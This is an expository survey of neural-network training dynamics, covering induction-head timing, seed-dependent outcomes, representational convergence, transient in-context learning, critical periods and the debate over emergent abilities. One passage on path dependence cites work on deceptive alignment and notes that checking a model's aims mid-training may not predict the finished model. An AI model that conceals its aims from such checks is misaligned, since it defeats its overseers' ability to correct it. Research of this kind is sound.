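In Pythia language models, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated pattern had begun to grow by step 128 and peaked at about step 30,000. The equation for induction heads gives about step 390 as the time they appear in Pythia, so the influence began to change a little before that. The influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training but soon became harmful, as the model learned to tell them apart.

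Lee and colleagues report the most practical result. They trained a small language model and found that giving extra weight to repeated patterns just as its induction heads began to form sped up their formation much more than doing so earlier. This is a rare case in which knowing a model's stage helps predict how data will affect it.

But this doesn't mean training has to happen in distinct stages. Gradient descent always depends on the current parameters, so the effect of an example depends on what the model has already learned, whether or not there are stages. In the linear network, a researcher could predict when training on the dog will start to hurt performance on the sparrow from how much of each pattern the network has learned, which changes continuously. The stage is a convenient summary of those amounts, and it is more useful in a language model, where nobody has a list of the patterns.

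### One size, two clusters of results

Chance affects some narrow skills more than it affects average test scores. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one for models that had not, with few in between. The two clusters remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error instead of the share of exactly correct answers.

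As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. Someone who trains one model of each size can easily mistake this for a sudden jump. Suppose that successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many seeds | Score of any one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 20% | 22% | 5% or 90% |
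| Second | 40% | 39% | 5% or 90% |
| Third | 60% | 56% | 5% or 90% |
| Largest | 80% | 73% | 5% or 90% |

The average across runs rises steadily with model size. But a researcher with one run per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 90%, and the size at which it appears depends on luck. There is also a 39% chance that at least one larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

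Size still set a threshold. One-layer models never learned to handle longer numbers, however wide they were. Successful runs appeared quite suddenly once models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. But most runs at that size failed, so a single run would probably have made the skill seem to need a much larger model than it does.

Zhao and colleagues found the same split in grammar. They trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training questions fitted both the rule of moving the main auxiliary verb and the rule of moving the first one. Only moving the main auxiliary gives correct English for a sentence like "The unicorn that has slept does move". Among six-layer models trained from 80 random seeds, most followed the correct rule on every test sentence, while some followed the wrong one every time. Adding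 sentences that favour the correct rule led more models to learn it, but even with the most favourable mixture, some did not.

Because training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took finished models from the Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random parameters, and continued training 80 copies on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they did not give their answers in the required form. With 10%, the copies split into two clusters, and with more than 20%, all of them scored at about the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with 10%. The experiment mostly tests whether a model relearns the format of a multiple-choice test, and all the copies shared most of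 their starting parameters, so it may not represent how knowledge or reasoning first develops.

### Finding the right tokens to attend to

Baherwani and colleagues looked for the same kind of chance within training runs. They used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found the first checkpoint at which a model's most likely next token was correct. One task was to finish copying a string that had already appeared in the prompt.

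Models of the same size learned the same skill at very different steps. Some of the smaller ones never learned to finish the string, while all ten models at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In individual runs, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, so the suddenness doesn't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. But after step 512, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart, so the jump could still be a gradual change over a large amount of text.

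To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues transplanted attention patterns between checkpoints:

1. Take the first checkpoint that gives the correct answer and the one just before it.
2. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record each attention head's pattern, which is how much weight it gives to every earlier token.
3. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but force one head to use its later pattern. Everything else stays as it was.
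4. Note how much the probability of the correct token rises, and repeat this for every head.
5. Force the 16 heads with the largest effects to use their later patterns together.

This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. For copying, the important heads included one that attends to the previous token and one that attends to the token to be copied. The test also worked for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

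The earlier checkpoint could apparently already do the rest of the task once it had the right tokens. The test makes this look easier than it is, because in a copying task the location of the right token is most of the answer. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure success. Across different copying prompts in the largest models, the sets of heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads picked at random. So part of the mechanism is shared across prompts, but much of it varies.

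Artificial tasks show why such patterns are hard to find. In a parity task with 8 input bits, a small transformer could learn any pattern. With 32 bits, it almost always failed to learn within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on just one input or on all of them. In another task, each new cell in a row depended only on three neighbouring cells in the row before. Longer rows didn't make this rule more complex, but the model took longer to start making progress, and with 512 cells it learned nothing in 10,000 steps. Pushing its attention towards the right cells cut the wait to about 100 steps.

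Baherwani and colleagues found that more attention heads helped in both tasks, even when the model's total width stayed constant, as long as each head did not become too small. They suggest that each head learns separately, so adding heads makes it more likely that one will learn the pattern. This would explain why larger models acquire skills earlier and more reliably, with no particular size at which a skill becomes possible.

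### Common skills on schedule, rare ones by luck

Two of these results seem to conflict. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form at a predictable time, whatever the model size and almost whatever the seed, while Baherwani and colleagues found that size and seed both matter a great deal. Part of the difference is in what they measured, since a head can start attending to the right token long before the model answers a particular prompt correctly. How often a skill is useful probably matters more, which is consistent with the quantization model. Induction heads help with a large share of tokens, but completing one particular kind of pattern helps in few passages, so when a model learns to do that may depend on a chance combination of starting parameters and data.

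If chance affects which narrower skills a model learns and when, the stage view is most accurate for the earliest and most general skills, which arrive in the same order because they help so much in predicting the training data. Narrower skills don't seem to follow a fixed sequence in every run. The data-and-compute view doesn't fully explain them either. Model size and data still determine the odds, but two developers with the same model, text and budget can end up with different abilities, so a forecast would have to give a probability instead of a date.

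Nearly all this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards. Baherwani and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters, Zhao and colleagues at 1.5 billion, and even the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model used for the induction-head equation is small. Chance may matter less in large models, as it did in the larger Qwen model, because they have many more heads that could learn a pattern. Or it may matter just as much, but for harder skills. Testing this would take many complete training runs of a large model that differ only in the seed, and developers usually pay for only one.

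## Whether training heads towards a fixed end

Training pushes a network towards a lower loss, but many different networks can have the same low loss. The claim that training heads towards a fixed end therefore requires separate runs to finish with similar internal workings or abilities, not just a similar loss. This claim is modest if the runs differ only in their random seed, and very strong if they also differ in their data and objective.

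### Comparing what two networks treat as alike

The best-known argument for a common end is about representations, the long lists of numbers into which a network turns each image or sentence. Inputs that the network treats as alike get similar lists. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if the networks learn from different kinds of data with different objectives. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

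Two networks' lists can differ in length, and their numbers have no common meaning, so researchers compare neighbours instead. They give the images from $n$ captioned pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture they find the $k$ others that each model places closest to it, and work out the average overlap:

$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

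Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia and $k=10$. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, and two identical models would score 1. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of 10. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks were more alike than the weak ones.

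They suggest three causes. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and simplicity bias steers them away from needlessly complicated ones. They also have a proof for an idealised world, in which a camera and a written record each register every event in their own way, without losing anything. A network that learns to tell events that happened close together from random pairs ends up, under mild conditions, with similarities equal (up to a constant) to

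$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If two events each make up 1% of observations and 0.1% of nearby pairs consist of one followed by the other, $K$ is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. The camera's images and the written record contain the same frequencies, so networks trained on either should arrive at the same value.

Real images and captions each leave things out, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Even in the idealised world, $K$ depends entirely on how often events occur together, so changing those frequencies would change where training ends. The Platonic hypothesis is therefore compatible with the data-and-compute view, because the end it describes comes from the data and the objective rather than from a schedule built into the network.

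### What survived the re-tests

Larger models can look more alike because of how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the models' full tables of similarities, and the score expected by chance rises with the length of the lists of numbers that represent each input. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models allow 2,304, so the deeper pair is more likely to produce a high score by chance.

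To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and found the best match again. They repeated this many times and took the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded, $\tau$, as the new zero:

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.20. Across 204 pairs of models, it lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models come to agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

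You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think this agreement extends beyond close neighbours (*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*). For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also generally grew with ability after the same correction. The trend flattened when they also required the links' lengths to match.

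A more serious objection is that 1,024 pictures are too few. If only a handful of them show cars, a vision model and a language model will both group those together. With millions of pictures, the vision model might match a car to others photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption to captions about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between one such pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections, so the measure doesn't force the score to collapse. Overlap between images and text also held steady when $k$ was kept at 1% of the collection. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them.

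Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend had continued. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, newer language models did not agree more with the vision model as their scores rose. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer ones' agreement less accurately than their average did. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. A fixed vision model could limit the agreement, but the levelling off appeared with all four sizes of vision model they tried.

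Language models agree with each other much more closely. When six of them, from different families, processed detailed captions of pictures from the same category, the rank correlations between their orderings of the distances were 0.94 to 0.98. By this measure, networks that learn from similar data end up much more alike than networks that learn from different kinds of data, as one would expect if data determined where training leads.

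Some of the similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on reasoning problems. It reports that untrained models with random parameters scored higher than trained ones on CKA, a measure of how similar models' internal representations are. Comparisons of trained models therefore need untrained models as a baseline.

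### Where a common end would come from

An experiment could separate the possible sources of a common end. Researchers would build two artificial worlds with different statistics, for example by changing which events tend to occur together, and train networks of the same design on data from each. Each explanation predicts which pairs of networks should finish with similar representations:

| Pair of networks | End built into learning | End set by the world's statistics and the objective | Similarity due to shared examples |
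|---|---|---|---|
| Same world, same objective, no shared examples | Alike | Alike | Different |
| Same examples, different objectives | Alike | Different | Alike |
| Different worlds, same objective | Alike | Different | Different |

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, ran parts of such an experiment with small image and language models. They first varied how many training examples two models shared. In most cases, models that shared more examples developed more similar representations. The researchers then trained pairs of models on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits, but varied how much the two models' tasks overlapped. The tasks ranged from no overlap, where one model named the shape and the other named the digit, to full overlap, where both named the shape, digit and colour. The models became more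 alike as their tasks overlapped more.

Both results are evidence against training heading towards the same end whatever the data and objective. But the second experiment changed the difficulty of the tasks as well as their overlap. Models with separate tasks had to distinguish 8 shapes or 10 digits, while models with identical tasks had to distinguish 800 combinations. Harder tasks may make models more alike even without overlap, as Huh and colleagues would predict. All the pairs also shared an architecture, so the experiment can't show how much of the similarity came from the architecture.

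Separating the effect of shared training data from that of shared structure in the world is much harder with large models, because their developers all draw on the web. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) argues that fully independent training data is unattainable at that scale and treats separating the two as an open question.

### Abilities that appear and then fade

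In-context learning doesn't always last through training, even when it is enough to solve the whole training task. This counts against the idea that training heads steadily towards one set of abilities, because a model should then keep each ability it learns.

Chan and colleagues had stopped their character-labelling experiment after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran most of their versions for 50 million. Every training sequence included three labelled drawings of the character the model had to identify, so it could always copy the label instead of memorising it. On the test with randomly assigned labels, where only copying works, accuracy rose, peaked and then fell towards chance as the model gradually switched to memory. The training loss kept going down the whole time.

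Singh and colleagues describe this as the opposite of grokking, because a more general solution gives way to a narrower one. Deeper models also lost the ability, though using more characters slowed the decline. Penalising large weights, a standard way to discourage overfitting, seemed to prevent it, and the memorised labels faded instead.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes the fading of in-context learning to two strategies that both compete and help each other during training. In-context learning develops faster, but the data can favour the other strategy in the long run. According to the paper, in-context learning lasts if the examples in the sequence use the same drawing that the model has to label, rather than other drawings of the same character. A small change in the data or the training settings changes which strategy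 the model ends up with, so memorisation is not a fixed final stage.

These models saw the same drawings over and over, about 32,000 in the standard version. A language model's training text keeps introducing names and phrases that the model hasn't memorised, so copying from context remains more useful. There is one reported case of partial loss in a language model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how strongly the best induction head in each Pythia checkpoint attends to the token it should copy. In the 70-million-parameter model, this score reached 0.93 but had dropped to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens, less than a quarter of the way through training. This result comes from one run of a very small model. The score also tracks only the strongest head, so the model could have lost less of its copying ability than the drop suggests if several heads had come to share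 the copying.

### When the route leaves a mark

Two training runs with the same data and objective might still produce different models because of what happened early on. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes training as having high path dependence if different runs can converge on very different models, and low path dependence if they converge on similar models whatever the details of training.

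*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* breaks the idea into separately testable claims, distinguishing consistency over time (whether a model halfway through training predicts the finished one) from consistency between runs. If early structures survive, developers can check a model's aims halfway through training and expect the result to hold, but if later structures replace them, the check may be worthless even when every run ends at the same place. The essay leaves open whether the two kinds of consistency tend to trade off.

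The evidence so far differs from skill to skill. One reply to the essay cites induction heads as evidence against path dependence, because they form at about the same point in models of many sizes. The small models that learned one of two rules for forming questions, depending on their seed, are evidence for it. Another reply argues that path dependence is a property of particular training methods, which developers could choose between. Studying each method separately seems more useful than looking for one answer for all of machine learning.

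The clearest form of path dependence is the critical learning period, a time early in development when a temporary problem with the input has a permanent effect, as can happen to an animal's eyesight. Achille and colleagues reported such periods in artificial networks in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) shows that they can arise without biology or a complicated architecture. They depend on the network's depth and the structure of the data, and involve competition between sources of information.

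The two-table network of Saxe and colleagues shows how such competition can work. Suppose it has two inputs that carry the same information, like two eyes, each with its own pair of tables. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the amounts learned through each, then

$$\frac{da_1}{dt}=\frac{2}{\tau}\,a_1(s-a_1-a_2),\qquad \frac{da_2}{dt}=\frac{2}{\tau}\,a_2(s-a_1-a_2)$$

Both amounts grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio stays constant while both eyes are open. If both start at 0.001, with $s=1$, and the second eye is covered until $a_1$ reaches 0.1, the ratio becomes 100 to 1 and stays there. The finished network relies on the first eye for 99% of its answer, although the second eye was uncovered when the network had learned only a tenth of the pattern. If the second eye is instead covered for the same length of time after training has finished, and then uncovered, the final shares are about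 two thirds and one third. With a single table for each eye, covering the second eye early would leave shares of 55% and 45%.

All of these networks reach zero loss when they receive both inputs, so their different training histories would show up only in a test with the first input blocked.

Chen and colleagues found that BERT had lasting trouble forming its grammatical attention heads if an early penalty on them went on too long. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier research had found critical periods early in training but had not established exactly when they occur. It proposes a way to locate them so that developers can stop using resource-intensive training techniques once they no longer help.

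Any lasting effect of the order of ordinary training text is harder to identify, because a new random seed usually changes the starting parameters as well as the order. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to keep the starting parameters and texts the same, change only the order, and test for specific behaviors as well as average scores.

The case that training heads towards a fixed end regardless of data and objective is weak. Networks trained on similar data for similar purposes do converge, in that they become broadly alike, but abilities can still fade and early events can have permanent effects. Predicting where training will end therefore requires specifying the data and the objective, and for some skills the early history of the run.

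## Sudden jumps with model size and the dispute over measurement

The best-known claim about sudden change in AI is about finished models of different sizes. Some abilities seem to be missing from every small model but present in a large one. If nobody could have predicted these abilities, then a model's size, data and expected loss are not enough to forecast what it can do, which would be a serious gap in the data-and-compute view.

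### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted it. As compute increases, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale and then rises well above chance. Many of the paper's examples use few-shot prompting, in which a model sees a few solved problems before the question but gets no further training.

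| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3\times10^{22}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| MMLU exam questions, average over 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1\times10^{23}$ |
| TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0\times10^{23}$ |
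| Word in Context, which asks whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5\times10^{24}$ |

Each figure is the scale at which an ability first appeared. Some techniques also started to help only at a certain scale. For example, asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem beat ordinary prompting only from about $10^{23}$ FLOP.

These sizes are not fixed requirements, and Wei and colleagues did not claim they were. Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, GPT-3 (175 billion) and Google's LaMDA (137 billion), did not. One possible reason is that PaLM's training data was better.

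Many of the jumps also occur between models that differ greatly in size. Gopher did no better than guessing on MMLU at 7 billion parameters and much better at 280 billion, but the comparison included no Gopher model in between, so it can't show whether the rise was sudden.

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. Its creators scored each task for "breakthroughness". If $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the results of ever larger models, the score is

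$$\frac{\max_i y_i-\min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_i-y_{i-1})^2}}$$

with a minus sign if the worst result comes from a larger model than the best. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 and the median step is 10, so the breakthroughness is 8.5. If the first three models had scored 5.0%, 5.1% and 5.2% instead, it would be 850. The measure responds much more to how flat the curve is before the jump than to how big the jump is.

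Researchers also disagreed about which tasks improved suddenly. The BIG-bench paper counted identifying chemical elements among the breakthroughs, while Wei and colleagues, who sorted the tasks by hand, listed it among the tasks that improve smoothly.

### How an all-or-nothing score creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a simpler explanation, and the paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They start from the assumption that a model's loss per token of the answer, $\ell$, falls smoothly as models grow. The probability of getting a token right is then $p=e^{-\ell}$. If a test accepts an answer only when all $k$ tokens are right, and errors are independent, the share of accepted answers is

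$$p^k=e^{-k\ell}$$

For a ten-token answer this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Loss per token | Average wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 3.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 0.70 to 0.80 adds only 8 percentage points to the last column, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 55. A researcher who tested only a few model sizes and looked only at the last column would see almost no improvement and then a sudden jump.

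Accuracy rises at a larger model size when the test requires longer answers. Suppose that the loss per token, $\ell$, halves whenever a model becomes ten times larger. Half the answers of $k$ tokens are entirely correct when $k\ell=\ln 2$, so reaching that point with ten-token answers takes a model ten times the size needed for five-token answers. The threshold in this case depends on the test as much as on the model.

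Some published figures look quite different after this correction. Berti and colleagues cite an early result in which models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters got 1%, 8% and 80% of three-digit additions right. If each answer had three digits, each right or wrong independently of the others, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit would then rise by 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between the first two models and by 13 between the last two, so the improvement does not speed up. This calculation is rough because some sums have four digits and a token can contain more than one digit.

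Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not really independent. If a model that gets one token wrong tends to get the others wrong too, more answers will be entirely correct than the table shows. In the extreme case, where every answer is either completely right or completely wrong, the last column equals the first and the scoring creates no jump.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, the share of entirely correct answers jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with model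 size.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also added more test questions, because a small test can miss rare successes. A model that gets each token right half the time gets a ten-token answer entirely right about once in a thousand attempts, so a test of 200 questions would show no correct answers 82% of the time. With more questions, even the small GPT-3 models did better than chance.

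Berti and colleagues are not convinced, because the second result appears on a logarithmic axis, which makes jumps look smaller, and accuracy on the longer answers still rises from below 10% to nearly 100%. This is a fair objection to the word "smooth". But the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, so the data can't show a sudden jump between them either.

The second test covered published BIG-bench results. Of the 39 preferred scoring methods for BIG-bench tasks, at most 5 showed any sign of emergence. More than 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled as emergent appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice score that counts an answer as right if the correct option has the highest probability. If most BIG-bench tasks use these two scores, most emergent tasks would use them anyway, so the 92% should be compared with the share of all tasks that use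 them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that a few jumps will appear by chance among the roughly 88,000 combinations of more than 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and about 10 model families. Small tests make such jumps more likely. One of the emergent tasks that Wei and colleagues examined closely had only 32 questions, so a model's score could easily be off by 9 percentage points.

In the third test, the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where nobody had reported any. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an "ability to reconstruct" appeared suddenly. Networks that recognised handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for labelling every character in a group correctly.

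The image experiments prove that scoring alone can create a jump, but not that it created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more careful, stating that some earlier claims appear to be mirages but that language models may still have emergent abilities.

### Whether partial credit is the right measure

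For many uses, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit is wrong. In the table above, a user would find the model with 0.70 accuracy per token useless and the one with 0.99 mostly reliable. This change in usefulness is real and can be steep, even though accuracy per token improves gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure depends on what people want, and say they know of no study of whether human judgement has such thresholds.

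Partial credit can also reward answers that are far from correct. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but its edit distance is only one because a single digit is wrong. A model whose edit distance improves is getting closer to the right string of digits, but it may not be getting better at arithmetic.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated the objection about scoring. They rescored three tasks with several measures that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these measures also bend the curve. BLEU, which researchers mainly use for translations, checks how many runs of one, two, three and four tokens also appear in a reference answer, then takes the geometric mean of the four rates. A run of $n$ tokens is entirely right with probability $p^n$, so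 with independent errors the result is roughly

$$\left(p\cdot p^2\cdot p^3\cdot p^4\right)^{1/4}=p^{2.5}$$

If accuracy per token triples from 0.3 to 0.9, BLEU rises about sixteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.77. The same problem affects a reported jump in French-to-English translation that Berti and colleagues cite as evidence against the mirage argument. But Wei and colleagues also saw the jumps with BLEURT, a score that comes from a trained model and doesn't follow BLEU's formula.

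### Multiple-choice questions

The ten-token argument doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single choice. Here the proposed cause is the threshold between right and wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. If $Z_s$ is an underlying continuous score for a model of scale $s$, and the test only records whether it exceeds a pass mark $\tau$, the result is

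$$A_s=P(Z_s>\tau)$$

which can change sharply while $Z_s$ changes gradually.

How sharply the average score rises depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. Suppose that $Z_s$ rises by 1 on average with each tenfold increase in compute, and that individual questions vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.2. The share of questions passed then goes from 2% to 98% within a sevenfold increase in compute. With a standard deviation of 2, the same rise takes more than eight tenfold increases. A threshold for each question therefore can't explain a sharp jump in the average over thousands of varied questions. Many of the questions would also have to become answerable at about the same scale, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

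A smooth score used in place of the threshold can improve even when a model is no better at choosing the right answer. Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answers to three multiple-choice tasks and found that it fell even among small models that were only guessing. But the loss on the wrong answers fell too, and the two diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose. Suppose one model gives each of four options a probability of 1%, and a larger one gives each 20%. The loss on the correct option falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but both models are guessing, because the larger one has learned only that the answer will be one of the options.

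The smooth score that Schaeffer and colleagues used, the Brier score, has a similar weakness. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that knows nothing about the questions scores 1.5 if it always puts all its probability on A, but 0.75 if it spreads its probability evenly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that only improvement beyond 0.75 should count. LaMDA's jumps on four BIG-bench tasks had seemed to disappear under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, and if so, only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on those tasks.

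### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues also trained their own models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, tested the checkpoints on 12 sets of problems, and plotted the results against pretraining loss instead of model size.

On eight of the tests, including general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were the exam MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For the two exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct option. It also remained when they used the Brier score, once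 they took 0.75 as the level of guessing.

This evidence is stronger than the earlier comparisons because it includes many checkpoints on both sides of the threshold. It also suggests that size matters mainly through its effect on loss. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores, which was not true of models with the same compute. A small model could therefore gain an "emergent" ability through longer training. Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have.

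The result mostly favours the data-and-compute view, since loss, which developers can forecast, determines when these abilities begin. It also shows a limit of that view, because someone who had only the scores of models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen a flat line and had no reason to expect a change.

However, Du and colleagues found that scores began to improve suddenly at the threshold and then rose gradually. They do not know why four such different tests share a threshold. They suggest that the reason is the tests' difficulty rather than their format, because scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start.

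The figure of 2.2 applies only to their data and their way of splitting text into tokens, so it can't serve as a general milestone. Berti and colleagues also cite a study in which, after a change in the kind of data, two models predicted text equally well but showed very different abilities.

### Newer evidence on both sides

The dispute has continued. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

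In a 2025 study summarised by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and measured how well models learned the biographical facts. They found two sharp transitions, one as the models grew and one as the share of biographies in the mixture increased. These transitions are hard to explain as an effect of how the models were scored, because both appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a continuous measure. The biographies were artificial and packed with facts, so it is unclear how often ordinary text produces such transitions.

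Zhao and colleagues found seed clusters, and Baherwani and colleagues saw jumps in token probability. Both findings appeared in continuous measures, so they also suggest that sudden jumps are not always artifacts of discontinuous metrics.

On the other side, Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. None of the 12 benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. Scores changed gradually, sometimes in waves, and on a few of the harder tests they fell among the largest models. This is good evidence that no general size threshold separates models that can do a task from models that can't. It is weaker evidence about jumps within one model family, because the models differ in data and training as well as size. If each family jumped at a different size, the average over all of them would still be smooth.

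*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a different objection from Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On this account, the many tasks on Wei's list all draw on the same few general skills. That would explain why several tasks improve at similar model sizes, but the general skills could still arrive abruptly.

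Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) think performance curves can't settle whether an ability is emergent. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers find a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. Berti and colleagues adopt this argument, which resembles Brainerd's demand for a separately measurable cause. Researchers have not yet applied this standard to most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed.

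The choice of score therefore explains much of the apparent leap in tasks with long exact answers, such as arithmetic. It doesn't explain the thresholds that Du and colleagues found on exam questions or the transitions in the loss on biographies. Many of the other listed abilities were tested on too few model sizes and questions to tell whether the score explains their jumps.

### Sudden and unpredictable are different claims

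Schaeffer and colleagues note that an emergent ability is supposed to be both sharp and unpredictable. People tend to argue about the first and draw conclusions about the second, but either can be true alone:

| | Predictable from smaller models | Hard to predict from smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | General-knowledge scores that rise steadily as the loss falls | Exam scores that climb slowly once the loss passes a threshold |
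| Sudden | Exact answers to long sums, if accuracy per digit follows a known trend | A skill that some runs learn fully and others never learn |

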